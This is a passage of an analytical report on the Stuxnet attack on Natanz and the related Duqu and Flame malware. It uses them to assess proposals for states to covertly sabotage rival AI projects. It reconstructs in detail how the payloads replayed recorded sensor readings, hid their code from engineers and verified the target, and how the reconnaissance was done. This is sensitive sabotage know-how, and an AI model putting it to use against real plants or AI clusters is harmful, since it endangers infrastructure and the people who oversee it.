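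Hendrycks and Khoja expect a defiant government to face burdens such as protecting its project and enduring harsher attacks later. These could in principle change its decision, but a government that expects superintelligence to make it dominant might gladly accept them. Mild, covert sabotage modeled on Stuxnet adds very little to these burdens.

#### Whether sabotage would work

The attacks might also fail. Mazarr restates the RAND view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies may spread training across many sites and that a government could move a military project underground.

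Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because AI projects have huge buildings, lax security and a fragile chip supply. This is a fair reply to the claim that such projects are out of reach. It also weakens RAND's point about hundreds of targets, because a saboteur who wants to spoil one training run does not have to destroy a whole industry. Their argument is much weaker on recovery, because they do not estimate how long a covert cyberattack would set a laboratory back.

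#### Escalation

An attack on an AI project might escalate into a much worse conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than escalation. Mazarr quotes Rehman and colleagues, who feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other almost to the point of paranoia and was liable to misread what it saw.

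Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself. They regard sabotage as self-defence and expect norms to change to accept it, as they did for mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are probably right that frightened states would consider sabotage even if nobody had named it.

That does not settle whether states should build their policy around it. The US nuclear threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite as successful deterrence also weakens their case. If it keeps rivals from attacking the American power grid, it may also keep them from attacking American data centres, at least in ways that do serious damage. Covert sabotage would be less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation, but it would also do less damage.

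The danger also depends on policy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each protect and disperse its own so that an early strike would gain little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making AI projects more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that heavy protection looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr can dismiss that worry because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one state could overpower the rest. If he is wrong, the promises of restraint would be much harder to keep.

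### Where the two camps part

Much of the disagreement about the cost of the preparations arises because Lewis priced the code, while Lindsay counted the organisations behind it. A great power that fears for its survival could easily find $300 million, so money may not matter much to it. Finding enough time is harder. If an attack on an AI project also needs years of reconnaissance and testing, the attackers have to start long before they know which project they will want to stop.

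Lindsay and Stuxnet's admirers agree that it broke centrifuges but disagree about whether Iran lost much enriched uranium as a result. Ivanka Barzashka and others have analysed the inspectors' figures, which can narrow that dispute. The Cato Institute points out that Iran's monthly output rose during the attacks. But a delay that was trivial for Iran might be important in AI. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month setback could have wiped out the American lead.

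How closely AI clusters resemble Natanz affects almost everything else. Lindsay's evidence that offence is hard comes from a secret plant with unusual machinery, where the attackers had to produce a particular physical effect. If AI clusters are more standard and easier to study, the sceptics' best evidence applies somewhat less to them. The admirers' evidence also applies less if the damage at Natanz depended on fragile centrifuges that have no equivalent in a data centre.

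Gartzke and people who think a short interruption can be decisive disagree about how easily the target can recover. Iran could install new centrifuges. An AI company can return to a saved checkpoint, but only if its engineers know that something went wrong and roughly when.

Stuxnet offers the least guidance on the risk of escalation. Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not threaten the American homeland as China can. Iran did not start a war over damaged centrifuges, but that is weak evidence about how a nuclear power would react to losing what it believed was the most important technology in the world.

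## What the code did to the centrifuges and how closely it was fitted to them

Stuxnet's two payloads indicate roughly how much the attackers had to know about Natanz. The valve attack in version 0.5 targeted the larger Siemens controller, the S7-417, and the rotor-speed attack in the 1.x versions targeted the smaller S7-315. Both attacks were meant to break rotors. Langner judges the valve attack about ten times as complex as the rotor-speed attack.

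### The valve attack

The first payload sabotaged the plant through a safety system, the three valves that isolated a failing centrifuge. Isolating several centrifuges in the same stage raised the gas pressure there, so Iran's engineers had given every stage an exhaust valve that released excess gas into pipes and tanks intended only for emptying a cascade in an emergency. Langner suspects that they designed this exhaust system between 2003 and 2006, since Pakistan's centrifuges apparently never failed often enough to need one. If so, an attacker with only the stolen Pakistani designs would not have known about the exhaust valves.

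McDonald and colleagues reconstructed the attack from the code:

1. The code waited for the cascades to settle into steady running, which could take about 30 days.
2. It took 21 snapshots of the plant's readings, one second apart, and then played them back in place of the real ones.
3. In each of six cascades it isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges. It isolated all the centrifuges in the two stages at each end, none in the feed stage, and between half and five-sixths of those in the other stages.
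4. It waited until the pressure near the feed stage passed five times the expected value, or for about two hours at most.
5. It opened most of the valves that serve whole stages, blocked any changes for another seven minutes, and went back to waiting.

Gas kept flowing into the feed stage but could no longer leave at either end, so the pressure rose in the 54 centrifuges that were still open. Zetter instead describes gas pouring into centrifuges whose exit valves had closed. The Institute for Science and International Security, which analyzed the attack with Symantec's help, concluded that all three valves on each affected centrifuge closed, including the one that let gas in. That agrees with Langner's analysis and is probably right.

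The institute could not explain why the code attacked only six of a module's 18 cascades. The reason may be that one S7-417 controller handled up to six cascades, as Langner found.

While this went on, the plant's own control program kept running, but it received the recorded readings and its commands no longer reached the valves. The automatic alarms therefore relied on the same false readings as the operators. Separate pressure controllers operated the exhaust valves, so the false readings alone would not have kept those valves shut. Langner thinks the code made these controllers misread their sensors, though he is not certain. Zetter says more simply that Stuxnet disabled the cascade's safety system.

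Zetter also told Congress that Stuxnet recorded normal operation for 30 days before the sabotage began. Langner found a recording of only 21 seconds, as did McDonald and colleagues, so the 30 days must be the wait before the recording. Such a short recording was enough because the cascade had settled during the wait, and a settled cascade's readings change little from one minute to the next.

### What pressure does to a rotor

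The gas inside a working centrifuge is very thin, and the spin presses it against the rotor wall, where the Institute for Science and International Security estimated a normal pressure of 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760). The code's limit of five times the normal pressure would therefore be 100 to 150 torr. This is close to the pressure at which uranium hexafluoride starts to turn solid, which is around 130 torr at about 27°C. Langner puts that pressure at about 100 millibar, or 75 torr, which would be right for a slightly cooler room.

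A solid deposit is dangerous because it rarely forms evenly. A rotor that is heavier on one side wobbles and can ruin its bearings or hit the casing. A uniform layer still adds weight that the spinning wall has to hold. Extra gas puts more strain on the rotor even when no deposit forms.

The institute calculated that the attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or about 18 percent, if those in the feed stage survived. If the feed-stage centrifuges failed too, the attack could destroy all 54 that were still open. The isolated centrifuges might also be damaged, because the gas trapped inside would keep circulating and heating up, and could clog the small scoops that draw it off. The institute admitted that this effect was poorly understood, because operators normally reopen the valves within minutes.

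It took the pressure limit as a sign that the attackers meant to damage or destroy centrifuges during the attack. Langner thinks they were trying to avoid mass destruction. If the gas had solidified throughout the cascades, each infected controller would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, and engineers who examined them would have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they broke early, perhaps some time after the attack ended.

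The limit supports Langner's view, since attackers who wanted the most damage could have left the valves shut. But the limit left little margin, because the code measured pressure near the feed stage and the institute expected pressure to rise faster elsewhere. If the attack worked as designed, some rotors would probably have crashed during it.

### The rotor-speed attack

A frequency converter, or drive, set the speed of each centrifuge's motor, and the later payload sent new speeds to the drives. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, last revised in February 2011, describes a repeating cycle. About 13 days after infecting a controller, the code set the drives to spin the rotors at 1,410 turns a second for 15 minutes. After about 27 days of normal running, it set them to slow the rotors to 2 turns a second and then bring them back up to 1,064, which took 50 minutes in all. Another 27 days later,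 the cycle began again with the higher speed.

The main accounts agree on the 15 and 50 minutes but not on everything else:

| | Zetter | Symantec | Langner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed ordered | 1,400 turns a second | 1,410 turns a second | 84,600 turns a minute |
| Waits | 26 days before the speed-up, then 13 before the slowdown | About 13 days before the first speed-up, then about 27 before each later attack | About a month between attacks |
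| Readings during the attack | Recorded data replayed | Plant's own program halted | Old values left on display, with no replay |

The difference in speed is trivial. Langner's figure is exactly 1,410 turns a second, and Zetter's is evidently rounded.

Symantec's figures for the waits before attacks are the best supported, because they come from a counter in the code. The counter starts at 1,187,136, rises by at most 60 a minute and sets off an attack at 2,299,104. At full rate, the first wait is (2,299,104 − 1,187,136) ÷ 60, or about 18,500 minutes (nearly 13 days). The counter restarts from zero after an attack, so each later wait is 2,299,104 ÷ 60, or about 38,300 minutes (nearly 27 days). Zetter seems to have reversed the two waits.

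Langner is probably right about the readings as well. He says the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet is that this version replayed earlier readings. During the attack the code suspended the plant's own program, so nothing updated the speeds stored in the controller's memory. Any screen that drew on that memory would have kept showing the speed from before the attack, which would have looked right because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation. Symantec's finding that the code halted the original program supports him.

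The later version also left the cascade's protection system alone. According to *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* (Albright and Stricker, 2010), it turned off the drives' warnings and safety controls, but Symantec found nothing in it to stop the plant from emptying gas out of the centrifuges. When a rotor cracked, the valves could still isolate the centrifuge. The operators would have seen a sudden run of broken centrifuges and had no explanation for it.

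### What speed does to a rotor

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated how fast the wall of an IR-1 rotor would move at the speeds the code ordered. At 1,064 turns a second, the wall moves at 334 metres a second. At 1,410 turns, it moves at 443 metres a second, and the IR-1's aluminium tubes can withstand only about 440 to 450, so the rotor would probably fly apart. The stress in a thin spinning tube grows with the square of the wall's speed, so this one-third increase in speed raises the stress by about three-quarters.

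Slowing down can break a rotor too. An IR-1 rotor consists of four tubes joined by three flexible steel sections, and it vibrates strongly at certain critical speeds. Its working speed is above some of these speeds, so it has to pass through them each time it starts or stops, and it may break as it does. Gas left inside increases the risk by unbalancing the rotor. Zetter adds that the separated isotopes mix again in a slow rotor, which would have left Iran with less enriched uranium than it expected, and at a lower level of enrichment.

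But the rotors may never have reached the speeds the code ordered. Albright and colleagues thought 15 minutes might be too short for the rotors to reach 1,410 turns a second, although the rotors might have broken before then. The slowdown command might have slowed them by less than 200 turns a second before it ended. In that case they would have passed through fewer critical speeds, and less of the uranium would have remixed. A slowdown that small would also weaken Langner's point that staff without ear protectors should have heard a whole cascade run down almost to a standstill and start up again.

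The 1,064 figure, the IR-1's official speed, is also odd because Iran often ran its centrifuges at about 1,007 turns a second so that fewer would break. Unless the plant's own program corrected the setting afterwards, the slowdown attack would have left the rotors spinning at 1,064, about 6 percent faster than their operators wanted.

### Why the attackers chose gradual damage

By the end of 2010 Langner had concluded that Stuxnet was meant to do its damage slowly rather than all at once. He later explained that Iran could have replaced even a complete loss, because in the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Pakistan had lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb. Repeated, unexplained failures might set Iran back about as far as a single disaster, and would add to its engineers' self-doubt.

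Secrecy was the other reason. Zetter notes that the code picked some of the valves at random so that engineers would see no pattern. Engineers who suspected the controllers would have found little, because when they called up a controller's program, Stuxnet removed its own code from the copy they saw. If they loaded a fresh program, Stuxnet infected that too.

This account fits the valve attack better than the later speed attack. The Institute for Science and International Security thought that the speed attack destroyed most of the centrifuges in each cascade it hit, so Iran removed many at a time and international inspectors noticed. Driving a rotor to the breaking point of its metal, even for only 15 minutes, is also an odd way to wear it out gradually. The valve attack is therefore the closer parallel when Hendrycks and colleagues compare quiet sabotage of AI training to Stuxnet, but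 its results are less certain, and McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether it had worked at all.

### What the developers had to know

Both payloads were target-specific. Before either did anything, it checked what it had reached against a description of Natanz:

| | Valve attack | Rotor-speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Siemens S7-417 | Siemens S7-315 with a particular communications module |
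| Layout | Modules numbered A21 to A28, with up to 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges in 15 stages | Up to six groups of 31 drives |
| Equipment | Valves and pressure sensors, labelled in the expected style | At least 33 drives made by Vacon of Finland or Fararo Paya of Tehran |
| Normal running | Steady valves, with most pressures in the expected range | 807 to 1,210 turns a second |

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Natanz, but Iran had never told the agency which drives the plant used. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had either make, and pointed out that if the plant was the target, the attackers knew more about its equipment than the inspectors did.

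The payloads also relied on numbers that suited only one kind of centrifuge. Iran was developing a newer model with a carbon-fibre rotor, and Albright and Stricker calculated that at 1,410 turns a second the rotor's wall would move at 642 metres a second. Carbon fibre should survive that speed, although other parts, such as the lower bearings, might not. They expected Stuxnet to do less damage in a plant full of these centrifuges, even if every command was carried out perfectly.

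#### Why other machines were unharmed

By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. Zetter writes of millions, but Symantec's figure is a measurement. The real total was higher than Symantec's figure because the company could count only machines that contacted the attackers' servers.

Most of these computers were not connected to an industrial controller, so the payload had nothing to act on. Factories with Siemens controllers were also safe unless everything else matched. Albright and Stricker note that other industries use similar drives for equipment such as vacuum pumps, so the make of drive alone would not have identified an enrichment plant. The code also checked the number of drives and their speed, which ruled out nearly everything except enrichment.

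The checks were not quite perfect. Symantec found that remnants of the valve attack in the later version could alter three bytes on an unrelated controller whose program contained a data block with the same number. Owners of infected computers also had to clean them, even though no machinery broke.

#### Why a good fit was fragile

The same checks could have protected parts of Natanz, because Iran bought drives from several countries, including Germany and Turkey, and changed suppliers more than once. A cascade with drives the code did not target would have escaped the speed attack. Albright and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason the plant's first module, A24, showed no obvious widespread damage.

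The valve attack was even easier to disrupt. Version 0.5 checked the layout again each time engineers loaded a new program onto a controller. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which Langner says would have made the attack useless. He thinks the attackers must have expected such changes. Detailed knowledge of a target therefore became outdated, even at a plant that kept the same model of centrifuge for years.

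Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code* reported in September 2026 that an unidentified researcher had published a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code. But nobody can learn from code fitted to Natanz how another plant is laid out or what its normal readings are. Langner would add that the general approach still carries over. An attacker can learn from Stuxnet to look first for a physical weakness and then for the controller that governs it. An attacker targeting an AI cluster would still have to find the weakness.

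### From a careful version to a crude one

The discovery of version 0.5 showed that the valve attack was complete and had come before the speed attack. When Langner analysed the two payloads in 2010, he had first assumed that they worked together. He then supposed that the attackers had begun with the simple speed attack and moved on to the elaborate valve attack. Symantec's dossier had described the valve code, which was present but inactive in the later versions, as unfinished.

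The later version of Stuxnet was cruder and easier to detect than the valve attack it replaced. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that most of what the attackers spent on concealment went into the valve attack. The later version suspended the plant's control program for up to an hour at a time, which an experienced engineer would eventually have noticed. An infected monitoring computer also contacted the controllers every five seconds in a way that any specialist who looked at the traffic would have recognised as an attack. The later version's Windows exploits and stolen security certificates attracted antivirus researchers. The attackers also left the old valve code inside, which gave analysts their best evidence of what Stuxnet was for.

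Langner infers that the attackers had become less worried about being caught. He suggests that a small group of industrial control specialists lost the project to a larger organisation with a "center of gravity in Maryland", where the US National Security Agency has its headquarters. He thinks the new managers may have realised that they were testing a new kind of weapon, and that exposure would have the advantage of showing the world what the United States could do.

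Some independent evidence supports the idea that different developers took over. McDonald and colleagues found that version 0.5 was based mainly on one body of code and the later versions on another, and that the two differed enough to suggest separate developers. There is strong evidence that secrecy came to matter less. But it is a guess that anybody welcomed exposure, and Langner says he does not know whether the exposure was intentional.

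There are simpler explanations. McDonald and colleagues and the Institute for Science and International Security both thought the valve attack had probably achieved less than its makers wanted. Langner himself suggests that the attackers may have lost their way of putting code directly onto the computers of people who worked at the plant, which would explain why the later version had to spread by itself. Either problem would have pushed them towards a blunter attack even if their aims hadn't changed. McDonald and colleagues also report that there were other versions, which nobody has recovered, and one of those might show that the change was more gradual than it looks.

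## Duqu, Flame and the gathering of knowledge about the target

Stuxnet's payloads relied on details of Natanz that Iran had kept even from inspectors. The attackers had many of these details by November 2007, when someone submitted the first known sample of Stuxnet 0.5. Anonymous officials and intelligence sources have told journalists about spy software and an informant in the plant, either of which could have supplied the details. The attackers may also have used inspectors' reports, published photographs or the companies that sold Iran its equipment, but this is an inference.

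In 2011 and 2012 security researchers found Duqu and Flame, two spying programs related to Stuxnet. The known copies of Duqu are too recent to have scouted Natanz for Stuxnet. Flame may be old enough, but nobody has published evidence that it collected anything from the plant. Many people have nonetheless credited both programs with scouting it.

### How the attackers could have learned the layout

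The spy software is the "beacon" that Sanger's sources described. In the article that D'Ascanio reprints, they said it was meant for computers made by Siemens and an Iranian manufacturer. In an interview reported in GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said it mapped the plant's electronics and then "phoned home". No security company has identified a copy. In Dark Reading's *New Twist in the Stuxnet Story* (2019), Liam O Murchu of Symantec said its researchers had assumed an earlier version gathered information, but had been looking only for the destructive part.

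According to *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019), the informant was an Iranian engineer working for the Dutch intelligence service. The CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch for help in 2004. The engineer first set up a company that failed to get into Natanz, partly because the Iranians were suspicious. A second company, set up with Israeli help, got the engineer in as a mechanic. The job did not involve installing centrifuges, but the engineer could visit several times over some months and note how the plant's systems were configured. One of the article's sources said the attackers needed these visits to "update the virus accordingly". If so, they already had a draft of the code and used the visits to correct it. The sources did not say what the engineer recorded.

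The Dutch also knew a good deal about Iran's suppliers. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* describes them as uniquely placed to report on Iran's purchases of nuclear equipment in Europe and on the centrifuges. Purchase records could explain how the attackers knew which makes of drive to look for, though the inspectors did not, but they would not have shown how Iran's engineers had connected the equipment.

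Inspectors' public reports gave the number of centrifuges, the amount of uranium fed in and the amount of enriched uranium that came out, but did not describe the control system. McDonald and colleagues also found public descriptions of modules A24, A26 and A28, while the code accepted any number from A21 to A28. The attackers may have had a plan of the whole hall, or may simply have allowed for the neighbouring numbers. The inspectors' reports were probably more useful to them after an attack, when they could check for a fall in output or in the number of working machines.

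The well-known photographs of Ahmadinejad in the control room date from 2008, so they came too late for the first known version of Stuxnet. They could have helped with the 2009 version, but there is no evidence that they did. Langner learned a lot from Iranian footage, but he could check it against the attack code.

The code also hints at what its developers did not know. According to McDonald and colleagues, version 0.5 accepted three ways of numbering the centrifuges and from 3 to 30 pressure sensors for the stages of a cascade, but it required exactly 163 or 164 centrifuge valves. The developers apparently knew the exact size of a cascade but were less sure how the engineers had labelled its parts, or expected the labels to be inconsistent. The code read the engineers' project files to find each device, rated every cascade and chose the six with the highest ratings.

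So Stuxnet 0.5 carried out the last part of the reconnaissance itself, and its makers did not need a complete wiring plan beforehand, though they had to know how the plant behaved. The code would attack only if between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves had opened in the previous two days. These figures would be hard to guess from drawings and probably came from operating records or from watching a test cascade.

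### Duqu

Researchers at CrySyS Lab at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics found Duqu at a European organisation in 2011 and named it after the "~DQ" prefix in its file names. According to Computerwoche's *Duqu incidents detected in Iran and Sudan*, somebody in Hungary submitted the first sample to a public scanning service on 9 September 2011. CrySyS alerted Symantec in October, and most of the public detail comes from Symantec's *W32.Duqu* (2011).

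Duqu gave its operators remote control of a computer. They used it to install other tools, which recorded keystrokes, gathered system information and mapped the local network. Duqu had no code for industrial controllers. It did not spread by itself, but the operators could order it to copy itself to other machines on a network. Those machines passed their data back through the first one, so Duqu could reach computers with no direct internet connection.

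Symantec confirmed Duqu infections at what may be six organisations in eight countries: France, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Ukraine, India, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam. Other companies reported cases in Austria, Hungary, Indonesia and Britain. *The Flame*, by Kaspersky, a Russian security company that studied both Duqu and Flame, puts the total number of Duqu targets worldwide at fewer than 50. The targets included makers of industrial equipment. In its paper, subtitled "The precursor to the next Stuxnet", Symantec concluded that the attackers wanted design documents for a later attack on somebody else.

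Duqu is strongly linked to Stuxnet's developers. The driver that starts Duqu when a computer boots is almost identical to one in Stuxnet. Symantec concluded that Duqu's makers had Stuxnet's source code, which outsiders could not simply copy from an infected machine. Kaspersky's researchers named the shared code base "Tilded", after the "~d" in its file names.

The known copies of Duqu are too recent to have gathered information for Stuxnet. The developers compiled the oldest part on 3 November 2010, about five months after VirusBlokAda discovered Stuxnet. The first recorded infection is from April 2011, when Iranian officials reported an attack they called "Stars", which may have been Duqu. The operators were still adding modules on 18 October 2011. Symantec published its findings that day, according to *W32.Duqu-Malware* (2011), an alert from the US government's ICS-CERT. Somebody wiped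 the control servers two days later.

An older relative of Duqu could still have spied on Natanz. By default Duqu deleted itself after 30 days, so an infection from 2006 would have left little to find. In 2011, Kaspersky's researchers knew of at least 13 driver files but had copies of only six. Symantec suspected that something similar had come before Stuxnet but had recovered no files from it.

### Flame

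Flame became publicly known in May 2012. The UN's International Telecommunication Union had asked Kaspersky to look for malware that was deleting data across the Middle East, and the company found Flame during the search. CrySyS Lab studied the same program under the name sKyWIper, and Iran's national computer emergency team called it Flamer.

Flame collected far more than Duqu. CrySyS Lab's *sKyWIper (a.k.a. Flame a.k.a. Flamer)* (2012) lists the keyboard, screen, microphone, disks, network, wifi, Bluetooth and USB devices among its sources. It took extra screenshots when somebody opened a program such as a messenger. Kaspersky's Alexander Gostev told the Taipei Times (2012) that the attackers were especially interested in AutoCAD files, which hold engineering drawings. He said Flame also wrote short summaries of documents.

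BBC's *Flame* describes how Kaspersky's researchers took over some of Flame's control domains and logged the infected machines that connected to them. Iran had the most infections, at 185. Israel and the Palestinian territories together had 95, while Sudan had 32 and Syria 29. The total over the years was higher, because the operators infected a few dozen machines at a time, studied the data they collected and removed Flame from the machines that didn't interest them. The victims included individuals, state-related organisations and universities. In May 2012 Kaspersky saw no sign that Flame was aimed at any one sector, such as energy.

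Flame's age is harder to establish because its makers gave the files false dates. Kaspersky first dated most of the project to 2010 or later, then concluded that it had begun by the summer of 2008 at the latest. CrySyS Lab reported that a file name Flame used had been seen in Europe on 5 December 2007, in the United Arab Emirates in April 2008 and in Iran on 1 March 2010. A file name is weak evidence, and those files were about one megabyte, while the main module that CrySyS examined was six. They could have been early versions. If so, the first sighting in Iran still came after Iran had begun replacing broken centrifuges, although a Western security company's records probably cover few Iranian computers.

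Antivirus companies could have noticed Flame sooner. According to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Mikko Hyppönen of F-Secure said that it had been seen and filed in 2010 and 2011 but that nobody had recognised it as a threat. The operators shut Flame down in May 2012, but they had begun compiling a new version by February 2014, according to *Who is GOSSIPGIRL?* (2019) by Chronicle, a security company owned by Google's parent.

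#### The code Flame shares with Stuxnet

When Kaspersky announced Flame, it said that Flame and Stuxnet had no major similarities. Two weeks later, it withdrew this claim in *Back to Stuxnet*. In October 2010, its automatic system had classified an unknown file as Stuxnet, but the analysts thought the classification was a mistake and renamed the file. In 2012 they realised that the file was an early Flame module and that it closely matched Resource 207, a component of the 2009 version of Stuxnet.

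The Resource 207 module helped Stuxnet spread on USB drives and used a zero-day to gain control of Windows. The developers built it in February 2009 and dropped it in 2010, when Stuxnet had a newer way to spread. Kaspersky's *Resource 207* (2012) concludes that Stuxnet and Flame had separate teams that shared source code at least once. Kaspersky thought this was a brief exchange, but McDonald and colleagues later found that Stuxnet 0.5 was partly based on Flame's platform, so the connection goes back to 2007 and involves much more than one module.

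This is good evidence that the developers worked together. It is weak evidence of spying, because the shared module was built to spread Stuxnet and collected no drawings or settings.

### Did these programs scout Natanz?

The claim that Flame gathered knowledge about Stuxnet's target spread as soon as Kaspersky found the link between the two programs. Dark Reading's *'Conclusive' Link Found Between Stuxnet And Flame* reported that Flame appeared to have been a "precursor cyberespionage attack" to Stuxnet, and quoted Kaspersky's Roel Schouwenberg calling Flame "a kick-starter of sorts" for the Stuxnet project. But a developer can borrow code from a spying program that never infected the target.

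In 2012 Kaspersky also wrongly thought that Stuxnet was created in the first half of 2009, which made Flame look clearly older. Stuxnet 0.5 had already appeared on a scanning service on 15 November 2007, three weeks before the earliest reported sighting of Flame's file name. Flame's platform must have existed by then, since Stuxnet 0.5 used parts of it, but no public evidence shows Flame operating in Iran before that date.

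*U.S., Israel developed Flame computer virus to slow Iranian nuclear efforts*, a June 2012 Washington Post report by Nakashima, Miller and Tate, provides better support. Unnamed Western officials told the reporters that the two countries had developed Flame at least five years earlier as part of Olympic Games, and that it had mapped and monitored Iranian networks to prepare for cyber-sabotage. One former intelligence official called this "preparing the battlefield for another type of covert action". The timing and Flame's targeting of engineering drawings fit this account. But the officials spoke of Iran's networks in general and did not say that Flame had supplied the labels, valve counts or drive models in Stuxnet's code.

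Flame may have been the beacon, or one of several programs that did the same job. Or it may have spied on Iranian officials and engineers while a smaller program went into the plant. The officials' account makes it likely that Flame helped the wider campaign, but its part in the attack on Natanz remains a reasonable guess.

Fanny is a worm made by the Equation Group, a hacking team that many specialists link to the US National Security Agency. Chronicle notes that Fanny used two of Stuxnet's zero-days, including the one Resource 207 exploited, one to two years before Stuxnet's 2009 and 2010 versions appeared. This suggests that a third team shared its tools with the others. The timing also dates Fanny to about 2008, too late to have gathered information for version 0.5. Chronicle's researchers found no useful lead in Gauss, a later relative of Flame whose payload nobody has decrypted.

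Chronicle found a much older candidate in Flowershop, a spying program that was active across the Middle East from 2002 to 2013. Flowershop shares unusual code with an early Stuxnet component that contacted the control servers. The researchers named this component Stuxshop, and it has a 2006 date stamp. Flowershop's dates fit better than those of Duqu, Flame or Fanny, but again the shared code proves only a link between developers.

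### From first reconnaissance to first damage

The length of the reconnaissance depends on which event counts as its start and which counts as the first damage. The table gives the approximate number of years between the main candidates for each.

| Possible start | To late 2007, when the code probably reached Natanz | To late 2009, when Iran began replacing about 1,000 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
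| 2002: Flowershop is active in the Middle East | 5 | 7 |
| 2004: the CIA and Mossad ask for Dutch help | 3 | 5 |
| November 2005: someone registers the control servers | 2 | 4 |
| 2006: the idea reaches President Bush | 1 | 3 |

Dark Reading reported Symantec's working theory that the operation dated back to 2002. That seems too early for work on this plant, because Langner thinks Iran designed the exhaust valves between 2003 and 2006. A start in 2006 is too late, because the control servers already existed. The 2004 request to the Dutch is the earliest reported step aimed at Natanz, although the report of it relies on anonymous sources and the Dutch had already recruited the engineer by then.

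The first damage is harder to date. The Institute for Science and International Security saw possible signs of the valve attack in 2007, when up to 20 percent of the centrifuges crashed and the plant used more uranium than it should have for the amount it enriched. But these problems lasted most of the year, and Zetter puts the first infection in late 2007, so much of the trouble was probably ordinary for a new plant. The institute found a second possible sign in late 2008 and early 2009, when average output per centrifuge fell sharply. The number of machines stayed about the same, so poor performance by newly installed machines does not explain the drop. Participants also remembered mysterious failures in 2008. The institute called its conclusion preliminary.

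The work took about four years, counting from 2004 to 2008, though anything from three to five is plausible. The attackers spent part of that time watching the plant being built, since Iran was still setting up the first module in late 2007. A target that was already running might take less time to study. The work also continued after the first version of Stuxnet. The rotor-speed attack needed the makes and numbers of the drives, which the valve attack had not used, so the attackers had to find these out before the developers compiled the new version in June 2009.

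### Why spying looks like preparation for sabotage

A defender who found the beacon in 2006 could not have known whether its owners meant to measure Iran's progress or break the centrifuges. Zetter told Congress that spies and saboteurs can use identical tools to get into a network, study it and move towards the important machines. Intruders who came only to steal data can later decide to do damage, or hand their access to someone who wants to.

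Security researchers at first misread Stuxnet itself in this way. Because it searched for Siemens software, they took it for an attempt, probably Chinese, to steal the designs of industrial plants. They recognised it as sabotage only after taking apart the code, which included the payload. A defender who catches an intruder at an earlier stage may have no payload to examine. Duqu's operators could download new tools at any time. Flame had about 20 modules, and Kaspersky warned that the operators could add one for attacking industrial equipment.

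Michael Hayden, a former director of both the National Security Agency and the CIA, told Nakashima and colleagues that it is far harder to stay inside a network unnoticed and extract information than to "stomp around" causing damage. A successful spy has therefore already done the harder part of crude sabotage. For hidden sabotage like that at Natanz, the attackers still had to write and test a payload that would make the failures look natural. A defender who had discovered and understood the spying might have had months or years to act.

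The stolen files do not settle the question either. A drawing of a cascade would help a saboteur find the valves, but it would also help an analyst work out how fast Iran could make weapons material. American intelligence would have wanted the layout of Natanz even if nobody had planned to attack it. Similarly, a rival might want an AI laboratory's training code either to copy it or to sabotage it.

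Duqu shows that even years later it can be hard to tell whether spying was preparation for sabotage. Symantec expected another Stuxnet, but no known act of sabotage has followed from Duqu. Researchers later found a successor, Duqu 2.0, in Kaspersky's offices and at Swiss venues for the nuclear talks between Iran and six world powers, where its obvious purpose was to gather information. The operators may have planned sabotage in 2011 and dropped the plan, or they may have only ever wanted information.

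Defenders who treat every spy as a saboteur risk the overreaction that Kello feared, but those who assume that an intruder only wants information may leave it in place until the damage starts. Zetter's examples from 2025 are Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two sets of intrusions into American telecommunications and infrastructure that investigators attribute to China. They did not appear to be aimed at damage at the time, but Beijing could decide to use the same access for sabotage without breaking in again.

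## Replica centrifuges, delivery by insiders, and the cost

The attackers knew the layout of Natanz but not whether their code would break a centrifuge, so they tested it on replicas. They then had to get it into a plant with no outside connection. Outsiders know about both steps mainly from anonymous officials. Much of the disagreement over the operation's cost is about how much of this work to count.

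### Trials at Dimona and in American laboratories

In January 2011 William Broad, John Markoff and David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* that Israel had tested Stuxnet at Dimona, its heavily guarded nuclear complex in the Negev, citing unnamed intelligence and military experts who knew the site. Mail & Guardian's *Israel tested worm linked to Iran's atomic woes* (2011), which relayed the story, adds that the tests ran over the previous two years on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. Another summary, *Israel tested Stuxnet on Iran, with US help* (2011), describes the worm as the joint work of American and Israeli intelligence services.

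Sanger's 2012 account also described trials in the United States. Libya had bought centrifuges of the same basic design as Iran's from A. Q. Khan's network. When Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, the machines went to a weapons laboratory in Tennessee. The officials running Olympic Games borrowed some of them, built replicas, and divided the tests among several government laboratories so that the staff would not work out the tests' purpose. After some failed attempts, the code made centrifuges destroy themselves. Near the end of President Bush's second term, officials laid out the wreckage of one on a table in the White House Situation Room.

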